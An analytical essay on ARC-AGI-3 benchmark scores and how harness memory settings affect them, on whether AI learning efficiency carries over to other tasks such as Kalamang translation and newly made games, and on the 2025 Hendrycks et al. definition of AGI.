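The best models scored under 1 percent at first. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives launch scores of 0.37 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's April paper lists the same two models at 0.40 and 0.50 percent. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent.

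The table shows how quickly this changed. All scores are for single models on the foundation's leaderboard, and the December results come from Faisal.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
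| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, so the model might have been able to score higher than 30.16 percent. The foundation attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 turned the games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before.

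GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September scores, went further, recording in its notes where objects were, which controls changed them, and the order in which it planned to use the controls. One note, quoted with others in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, tracked the turn number, the model's position, that it was carrying nothing, and that it was facing west. Such notes are good evidence that the model was working out rules, because a blind search would not require them.

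### What a model remembers between moves

The two columns of the table differ only in what the harness lets a model keep between moves. OpenAI raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Its engineers read some of the model's games and noticed that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

They blamed two features of the foundation's harness. A reasoning model writes private text before it answers, to work out what is happening and what to try. The harness deleted this text after every action, so GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and a few short notes but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 frames.

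OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced one-sixth as much text.

Both of those scores are for the 25 public games, so it is fair to compare 13.3 with 38.3 percent and say that the settings tripled the score. The 38.3 percent isn't comparable to Opus 5's 30.16 percent, which was scored on harder, hidden games. OpenAI doesn't say which games the 7.8 percent refers to, but it is almost certainly the semi-private set, because the foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. If GPT-5.6's score on the hidden games had risen in the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22 percent.

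Chollet accepted much of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons between models less fair.

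The foundation's September tests of Astra are better evidence than OpenAI's because the foundation ran them on the semi-private games. It tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
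|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 96.7 percent with its memory intact, even with reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7 percent without that memory at the maximum reasoning setting. In the standard harness, it also did twice as well at "none" as at "low", possibly because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little private reasoning loses that reasoning after every move. If so, part of the difference between the rows does not reflect how well the model reasons.

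The standard harness treats all models alike, which is an advantage when comparing them, and it also tests whether a model can identify what is worth writing down. But the score is meant to compare machines with people, and the people tested in San Francisco remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and must rely on its notes. The Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer condition for this comparison, and its settings contain no advice about the games.

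The choice of harness greatly affects comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8, because the scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. In December, Astra's successor led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the provider's. Either the two models differ substantially in how well they take notes but barely in how well they learn games, or the games have become too easy to show how much the models differ in learning.

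### Harnesses that contain help with the games

Memory settings are general, but a harness can also contain strategies for specific games. The foundation published an extreme example as a warning. The program replays recorded human moves, so it scores 100 percent for action efficiency on the public games without learning anything.

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A team at Duke University let the model write code to search the record of its moves. The foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with Duke's. On BP35, it scored 0 percent either way.

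The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't seen. The example doesn't quite show that, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. It shows that the harness helped enormously on one new game, TR87, and not at all on another, BP35. The TR87 score would have poorly predicted the BP35 score, even though both games come from the same studio and follow the same design rules. Any inference from a few games to the rest has this problem, with or without a harness.

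Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who helped develop the Duke harness, and her co-authors later won first place in the 2026 competition's paper track with a method that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. This kind of search is useful in many tasks besides games. The foundation expects such ideas to move into the models companies sell, as step-by-step reasoning did. Its rule against special harnesses would then no longer exclude them.

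Press reports have mixed up the public and semi-private games here too. TNW says that a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The 30.2 percent is for the semi-private games, while Banwait lists Nvidia's perfect score as a self-reported result on the public ones.

### Do models fail to learn or fail to see?

Lost memory can cause a low score, and so can other problems that reveal little about a system's ability to learn. For its May analysis, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning, to find out where they went wrong. OpenAI's engineers say this analysis inspired their own, in which they traced much of the same kind of confusion in GPT-5.6 to the harness. A model's reasoning can show that it misunderstood a game, but the cause may lie outside the model.

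Banwait, an independent researcher, proposed another explanation in November 2026. In his view, the main obstacle is perception. A model that receives a frame as 4,096 numbers has to work out which cells are next to each other before it can recognise an object or a path, and it wastes actions when it gets this wrong.

He tested the idea on the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is about 10 actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro played it in four setups. With the raw numbers, it took 200 to 300 actions and still did not finish. With a picture of the same frame, it took 12 to 24. With a description of the scene as well, it needed 12, and when it could also write code, it needed 6.

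The differences are striking, but they come from one attempt per condition on one introductory level. The earlier study by Mitchell and her colleagues found the opposite for static puzzles, where models produced far fewer correct grids from pictures than from text. In July, the official harness sent each frame as text. If it still did in September, Astra reached 99.9 percent without seeing a picture.

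In a second test, Banwait gave the model a harder level with and without a briefing. It failed without the briefing and needed only 6 actions with it. But the briefing explained what the objects were for and how the game worked, and the game tests whether a player can work these out. The result shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but it gives no reason to attribute the failure to poor visual perception rather than to an inability to discover the rules.

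His complete system, Sarbloh, offers a better test of whether perception is the main obstacle. It includes a program that identifies objects and spatial relations and passes them to the model in a briefing. On the public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4 percent without the briefing and 63.5 percent with it. We would expect a larger gain if perception were the main obstacle, although the rest of the system may already have compensated for poor vision by letting the model analyse the frames with code.

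Sarbloh's best score on the hidden competition games was 16.53 percent, up from 10.98 percent for an earlier version. Its developer had added the briefing along with other changes, so we can't tell how much the briefing contributed. Sarbloh scored much lower on the hidden games than on the public ones, as we would expect, since the foundation designed the hidden games to be harder and unlike the public ones. The competition also limits systems to nine hours on a single graphics processor.

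Some of the failures that Banwait counts as errors of perception seem to be failures to learn the game, because Sarbloh was wrong about what the game required. On levels it never finished, the model typically changed its hypothesis about the goal eight times, compared with once on levels it cleared. In one game it classified the task as impossible after 739 actions, then made another 1,240 moves.

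His program's guesses about unfamiliar games illustrate why a player who can see everything on the screen still has to act to find out what each thing does. The program copied the screen perfectly in all 23 games that he had not used to develop it. But when it tried to identify the player's piece from the opening frame, it was right in only 6 of 14 games, and it correctly predicted which objects would respond to a click in 7 of 29 cases.

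### What the action count leaves out

The foundation chose to count actions because they apply equally to people and machines. Fewer actions usually mean fewer mistakes and less trial and error. In Chollet's terms, the count is a rough measure of experience, and it doesn't measure priors.

In each level, the player first explores to find out how the game works and then carries out a solution. The score counts the actions from both stages together. Suppose a level's shortest solution is 20 moves. A person who explores for 15 moves and then solves it in 25 takes 40 in total. A machine that explores for 20 moves and then calculates the shortest solution also takes 40. They get the same score, although the machine needed a third more experience to learn the rules.

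This affects the claim that Astra learned more efficiently than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says that action efficiency measures how much experience with a game a system needed. But part of Astra's advantage may come from better planning after it had learned the rules. ARC Prize could separate learning from planning by comparing each system's total number of actions with the shortest known solution, which it already estimates.

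Internal computation doesn't count as an action either, so a model can reason for an hour between moves, run simulations and reject a hundred plans without affecting its score. The foundation also tested Astra with a harness that let it run code. For a maze game, the model wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. This is intelligent behaviour, but it replaces actions with computation, and the human testers had no comparable tools.

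As with the grid puzzles, the foundation reports cost alongside the score. Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The run that scored 99.9 percent was cheaper, at $18,817, or about $342 per game. Participants in the human tests cost far less, receiving roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

Action counts were also meant to expose brute-force search. The foundation expected even successful systems to need many more actions than people, but Astra did not fit this prediction. According to ARC Prize, frontier models mostly either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. Sarbloh shows a similar pattern. In the run without the briefing, it lost 40.6 points, 29.3 of them on levels it never finished. For strong systems, then, the score mostly reflects how many levels they can work out,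 and counting actions makes less difference than the benchmark's designers expected.

Pre-training is a larger omission. The foundation removed language and familiar pictures from the games, but it could not exclude everything a person or a model might already know about games in general. Banwait's program looks for a bar at the edge of the screen that shows how many moves are left, identical icons that stand for lives, and an inventory. People learn these conventions by playing or reading about many games, and no infant knows them. His program found the move counter in 10 of 20 games, so such knowledge is unreliable but still useful. The score does not distinguish a model that already knew about move counters from one that worked out the idea itself.

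Developers can also train on similar games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep systems trained this way off its official leaderboard, but it can test commercial models only from the outside. A company could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and reward a model for winning them quickly, since a program can check whether a level is complete. Models might then become better at learning games without becoming better at learning anything else. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened between March and September.

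Practising on other games may be a poorer substitute for learning than practice was with the grid puzzles. The hidden games have mechanics that the public ones lack, and the player must discover several of them in each attempt. A system that practised on thousands of other games and then learned these in fewer moves than most people would have a real ability to learn games. But its developers would have trained it for that ability, so its success on the games would be much weaker evidence that it could succeed outside them.

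Scores in the open competition rose quickly once people worked on the format. At the end of June, the leading entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 1.21 percent on the hidden games. In December, the same team won with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. Part of the gain may come from test-time adaptation, which is the kind of learning the benchmark is meant to measure, but some must also come from what the developers learned over those months.

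### Scores that come apart

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored above 90 percent on each set of grid puzzles, but in the games GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. So the puzzles predicted performance badly even on a test by the same designers that relies on nearly the same core knowledge, although the missing memory accounts for some of the difference.

The gap between the games and mathematics is more surprising. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 with solving longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks. A person who could do that would almost certainly learn a simple video game without difficulty. The general factor makes it reasonable to infer from a person's proof that they could learn the game, and from their success at the game that they would do well at other mental tasks, but the first inference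 fails for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI would blame the harness rather than the model, and it would be partly right. But even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, compared with OpenAI's own estimate of 48 percent for the average person. A plausible reason for the remaining gap is that a mathematical problem states everything the solver needs, while these games require the player to decide what to find out. A system that is very good at mathematics may have had little practice at that.

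OpenAI also points out that the model won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is some evidence that the model could learn a new game outside the benchmark, but it is weaker than it sounds. The game resembles its predecessor and its cards state their effects in words, and ARC-AGI-3 excludes both kinds of help.

Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 on the games, using the same harness. Yet both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests, TNW reports. Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. Astra made fewer false statements than GPT-5.6 and did better at long office-type tasks, but it did worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

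If efficiency at learning games carried over to most other work, we would expect at least some of that eightfold increase to appear in the index. But the index could miss some carryover. It mainly measures what a model can already do, and learning faster is no advantage on tasks that require no new learning. The index may also have become too easy to show differences between the best models, since Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder version the next day.

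The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard-harness score in December, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it also topped the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65. One agreement and one disagreement among so few models can't establish how strongly the measures are related, but they do show that a tester who needs to know both how well a model learns games and how much it can already do has to measure both.

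### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

According to TNW, OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived, based on Astra's score of 99.9 percent. The foundation called the model a step change and a major milestone but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that claim was still lacking.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules, a definite end to every level and no chance events, and they all use the same small grid and a few controls. The foundation says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A new employee has to learn from colleagues who disagree with each other, and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. We would have to assume that none of these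 differences matters to infer from the games that a system could learn that job as well as a person.

The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing its standard after Astra's success. It considers a low score evidence against AGI because the score shows that people can easily learn something machines can't, whereas a high score only removes one such case.

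This asymmetry is sound if a low score reflects a lack of learning ability, but the harness dispute makes that less certain. Astra lost more than a third of the available points when it could not keep its reasoning, and other models may have lost points in the same way. Some of the gap between human and machine scores came from the foundation's testing software, although the foundation had presented scores below 1 percent as a gap in intelligence.

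The foundation now reports results with both harnesses. Faisal says it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

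## Learning a new language, rulebook or game: does efficiency carry over?

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people need. If it did so because it learns efficiently in general, it should also need little material to learn a language, a set of regulations or a game in another format. Even people who learn one task efficiently may not learn another efficiently. In Woodrow's experiment, people's gains on different tasks were only weakly related.

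Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, separate three abilities that a single score may not distinguish: learning quickly in a new domain, generalising within it, and carrying knowledge from one domain to another. A player generalises within a domain by, for example, learning what a mushroom does in Super Mario and using that knowledge on the next level. ARC-AGI-3 tests the first two abilities, but testing the third requires tasks of a different kind.

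### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a language model of 2023 could hardly have learned it in training. That year, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang to test whether models could learn a language from a book. The materials were a comprehensive grammar, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test. The best model in 2023 scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the spelling matches a reference translation. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

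Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each test set contained only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the person may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. To find out which part of the book helps, they separated its translated example sentences from its grammar explanations and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts. Their version of the score also accounts for word order, so it isn't comparable with the 2023 figures.

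| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Short selection of example sentences | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up more than four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the glossed sentences raised the model's score for translation into Kalamang by only 0.7 points. About 800 words of selected example sentences worked better in that direction than the whole book. A small translation model trained only on the book's sentences scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book.

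Someone who reads that Kalamang puts the verb last can apply this to a sentence unlike any in the book. Gemini seems to have relied mostly on similar sentences in the book. The explanations doubled its score when it had nothing else, but this may be only because they mention Kalamang words and their meanings. The test is therefore weaker evidence of learning from instruction than it first appeared.

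This may not hold for later models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was a fairly small model from 2024. But a current model may have been trained on the grammar or the test. *SIEVE* (2026), which still uses the test, leaves out sample questions to avoid leaking more of it.

### Rules and facts that appear only in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of contamination by using material that experts invented, altered, or took from sources too new or obscure for models to know well. Its 500 texts include the laws of a fictional country, the manual of a drone-delivery system and measurements of electrons in a magnetic field. Its 1,899 tasks require a model to apply what the texts contain. Without the texts, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks, so knowledge from training is rarely enough to solve them.

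Given the texts, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to count. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, would pass only about 17 percent of such tasks (0.9<sup>16.6</sup>). Some criteria also have little to do with learning. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failures involved a formatting error, and one criterion checks whether the answer gives the budget of a Star Wars film as stated in the source. The main results don't include a human comparison, so they don't show how well a careful reader would do.

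Models solved about 6 percentage points fewer tasks when they had to work out a pattern from data or reason about a simulated environment than when the text stated the rules. This may only mean that such tasks are harder. Models would have to rank differently on the two kinds of task to show that learning from data and learning from stated rules are separate abilities, but GPT-5.1 came first in all four of the test's categories. Some lower-ranked models did change order. For example, Tencent's HY 2.0 solved fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 overall, but more of those that require applying legal provisions.

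Preparing the prompt better does not seem to help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods of doing so did only slightly better than giving the model the full text.

### Newly made games

In their 2025 proposal, Ying and colleagues call a game novel only if the player has to discover rules, mechanics or goals that are hidden or changing. New levels of a familiar game don't qualify, and a recently written game may not either.

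Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, built 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. A language model wrote the code, and people played the drafts and asked for corrections. The researchers had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models got the same two minutes of playing time, but the game paused every second so that they could choose their actions. The best model reached 8.5 percent of the median human score, and models scored less than 1 percent of that median on 30 to 40 percent of the games.

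The 8.5 percent is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when some scores are close to zero. A model that reached 30 percent of the human level in 65 games and 1 percent in the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 9 percent but an ordinary average of 20 percent. The score also mixes learning with skill that players already have, which is a larger problem for our question. Many people know games like these, and the models received a description of each one. To isolate learning, we would need to know how much each player improved during the two minutes.

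The games in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) come much closer to the definition of a novel game. Each of the 70 games appears as a short string of text, and players must discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games include a separate mode where players can experiment without using up their moves.

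Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, while Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest model tested, won one. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. Many of these people enjoyed puzzles, and some played a single game for over an hour, so the result shows that people can win the games but not how well a typical person would do.

In the most useful experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games without the rules and 69 when the researchers told it the rules. It could therefore play almost all the games, and its main difficulty was working out the rules. We cannot tell from a low ARC-AGI-3 score alone whether a model failed to work out the rules or failed to play well once it had.

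Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini, which had scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. It took a median of 24 moves per level, compared with 23 for people. The rules it had to discover were similar to those in the original games, but the text versions are not exact copies because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Gemini could also keep its private reasoning between moves. A tester who knew only Gemini's ARC-AGI-3 score would have predicted failure on these games, so either learning efficiency depends heavily on the format or the ARC-AGI-3 score measured something besides learning.

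### One harness in three unknown worlds

Another way to test whether efficiency carries over is to try the same harness on different benchmarks. A harness that makes a model better at learning in general should help on more than one. With a harness called Prime Agent, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the hardest 20 games in DiG-bench it did no better than with a basic harness.

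Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had more success with a harness in which the model learns by writing a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays all earlier moves to check whether the program predicts their results. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without making moves in the game. When the model carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction so that it can revise the program.

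Schema was tested on ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench and MazeBench, where players look for 100 gems in a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms. The table compares Schema with another harness running the same model.

| Benchmark | Model | Other harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| DiG-bench, public games | GPT-6 Astra | 18.0 of 21 | 20.3 of 21 |
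| MazeBench, after 20,673 actions | GPT-6 Astra | 23 gems | 30 gems |

The DiG-bench figures are averages of three runs at the highest reasoning effort, but the perfect score in the paper's summary comes from one run. At medium effort the gain was much larger, from 8.7 games to 19.3. Training on the test probably doesn't explain the gains, because Astra's training data ended in April 2026, before either DiG-bench or MazeBench was released.

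In MazeBench, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 highest-ranked people collected a median of 29 gems, and the best collected 80. Four of the 50 stopped after 25,000 to 28,000 actions, with 9 to 21 gems. By this rough comparison, Astra with Schema used its experience better than those four people did.

Schema therefore improved learning in three environments that look very different. But in all three, a system can predict the result of each action and find out at once whether it was right, which suits Schema's method. Someone translating Kalamang from a book gets no such feedback. The results support carry-over between environments with hidden rules and immediate feedback, which is narrower than general learning ability.

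### Do the models come out in the same order?

Zeng and colleagues also collected published scores for many models on the three benchmarks. The table lists the models with scores on at least two of them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the hidden games with the standard harness, the DiG-bench scores are for all 70 games with the basic harness, and the MazeBench scores are for models without tools.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | DiG-bench games won | MazeBench rooms visited |
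|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | | 103 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 71.4% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.8% | | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 16.7% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2% | | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | | 22.9% | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | | 15.3% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 4.3% | 1 |

Models rank in a similar order on MazeBench as on each of the other two tests. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is about 0.85 for the nine models with scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and MazeBench, and about 0.94 for the six with scores on both DiG-bench and MazeBench. Only three models have scores on all three tests, which is too few to say much about how ARC-AGI-3 relates to DiG-bench.

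The agreement is also less impressive than the correlations suggest. Most of the models visited few rooms in MazeBench, so a difference of one or two rooms can change their order. The order also depends on which tools the models have. When they could run Python code, GPT-5.6 Sol visited 67 rooms and Claude Opus 5 visited 62, although Opus 5 had scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so two tests can rank models alike without measuring the same ability.

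All three tests are games with hidden rules. None of the twelve models is among the ten that Dou and colleagues tested on CL-bench, and the later Kalamang results above come from much older models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on both CL-bench and AI GameStore, but the top six models in AI GameStore did not differ significantly. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a model that learns games efficiently also learns well from a rulebook or a grammar.

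### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could give 30 or more models the same four kinds of new material: a game with hidden rules, an invented language, a fictional legal code and an unfamiliar kind of data. They would test each model with no material, then with one, four, sixteen and sixty-four units of it, and record how much material it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The score with no material would show how much useful prior knowledge the model has. The researchers would also test the models after telling them the rules, which would separate finding a rule from applying it, as it did for Gemini. People should take the same tests, with their own notes and enough time.

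The researchers would then have to separate learning from accumulated skill. Suppose that efficiency at games (*g*) and efficiency at languages (*l*) correlate at 0.7 across models, and that each also correlates with the score on a broad test battery (*b*). The correlation that remains after allowing for the battery is

$$r_{gl\cdot b} = \frac{r_{gl} - r_{gb}\,r_{lb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gb}^2)(1-r_{lb}^2)}}$$

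If both correlate with the battery at 0.8, the partial correlation between them is only 0.17, and there is little sign of a separate ability to learn. If both correlate with it at 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.64, and a common learning ability becomes much more plausible.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. A developer could train one of two copies of a model on thousands of games with hidden rules, then measure how much material each copy needs to learn the invented language. If the trained copy needs less, its practice at learning games has carried over.

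### Learning within a session and learning that lasts

In the DiG-bench, CL-bench and AI GameStore tests, a model's parameters stay fixed, and whatever it learns is in the text of the current session. Even if it learns a game perfectly, none of that learning carries over to the next session. Dou and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the parameters fixed, because retraining a model is expensive and can make it forget other things.

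But lasting learning requires abilities that these tests don't measure. A system has to decide what to keep, store it without damaging what it already knows, and retrieve it later without a cue from the new task. A model could fail at all three and still win every game in DiG-bench. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly count storing new memories as a separate ability in their definition of AGI.

Ordinary training, by contrast, changes a model's parameters permanently but usually takes far more examples than a prompt does. *SIEVE* uses the Kalamang materials to study how to train a text into a model's parameters, and compares this with leaving the text in the prompt. Training the grammar into the parameters would be useful in practice because a model that relies on its prompt has to process the 50,000-token version again in every new session, or 50 million tokens over a thousand sessions.

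Schema falls between the two. Its model doesn't change either, but its programs and notes stay in files when the harness shortens the session history. In one MazeBench run, Astra found out how sliding on ice works after about 2,600 actions. Nearly 25,000 actions later, when the harness had compressed the history at least 20 times, the model used the same code to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every move went as predicted. This is good evidence that written rules can preserve a discovery over a long run, but it doesn't show that the model could find and use the right file among files from hundreds of unrelated jobs.

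Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is designed to reward improvement from experience over a series of related tasks, with 301 tasks in six sequences. The top-ranked system is Claude Sonnet 4.6 using in-context learning, which means that it learns from text in its prompt without changing its parameters. Its average reward is 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, which can also keep files, has the same average gain, a slightly lower reward and a higher cost.

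In a stricter test, the testers would teach a system a language, end the session, and give it several weeks of other work. They would then ask for translations without supplying the grammar, and check that its older skills had not suffered. If they let it keep notes, they would count the time it spent searching them. They could then teach it a second and a third language. If the system had become better at learning languages, it would need less material for the third than for the first.

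## The 2025 definition of AGI: adding up ten human cognitive abilities

A simple form of this delayed test is already part of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, as one small item in a very broad battery. To test long-term memory, they suggest showing a system a limerick or a phone number, giving it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asking for the text in a new session. The group of 33, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It based its list of abilities on CHC theory, which was unusual. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the research on testing it in people.

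### Ten abilities worth ten points each

The battery tests ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a system that passes everything scores 100. For each ability, the table gives an example of what a tester might ask and the published scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8 | 9 |
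| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out which figure completes a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person from a face seen two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
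| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two spoken nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some items check whether a system recognises that a question has no answer. If asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign, it should reply that he never fought there. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to test a system's mind rather than its sensors and motors.

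In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models, so we can't use its scores to judge newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Pass marks and the grader's judgement

Each ability consists of narrower ones worth a few points each, and a system usually earns those points by reaching a pass mark. For the two points in science, it needs the top grade on Advanced Placement exams (college-level exams for American high-school students) in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Hendrycks and colleagues want evidence of appreciable scientific knowledge rather than knowledge of every subject, so a system that knows no biology can still get full marks in science.

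The 2025 definition measures induction with two private sets of matrix puzzles and compares the results with human norms. A system earns no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above. It can earn up to two points with the puzzles described in words and up to two more with pictures, for a maximum of four.

With pass marks like these, equal improvements don't earn equal points. To get the four points for not making up facts, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5 percent on a set of short factual questions. Cutting the rate from 50 percent to 6 percent adds nothing to the total, but a further cut to 4 percent adds four points.

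The definition describes tasks rather than specifying a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues often name existing datasets, but they usually treat a good result on one as necessary but not sufficient, because a system can solve every item in a dataset without being able to do the task in general. A model might solve nearly all the problems in a published set about pens and salaries and still fail when a problem includes an irrelevant number. If a dataset leaks or becomes too easy, graders can replace it without changing the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation has to issue a new benchmark when this happens to one of its own.

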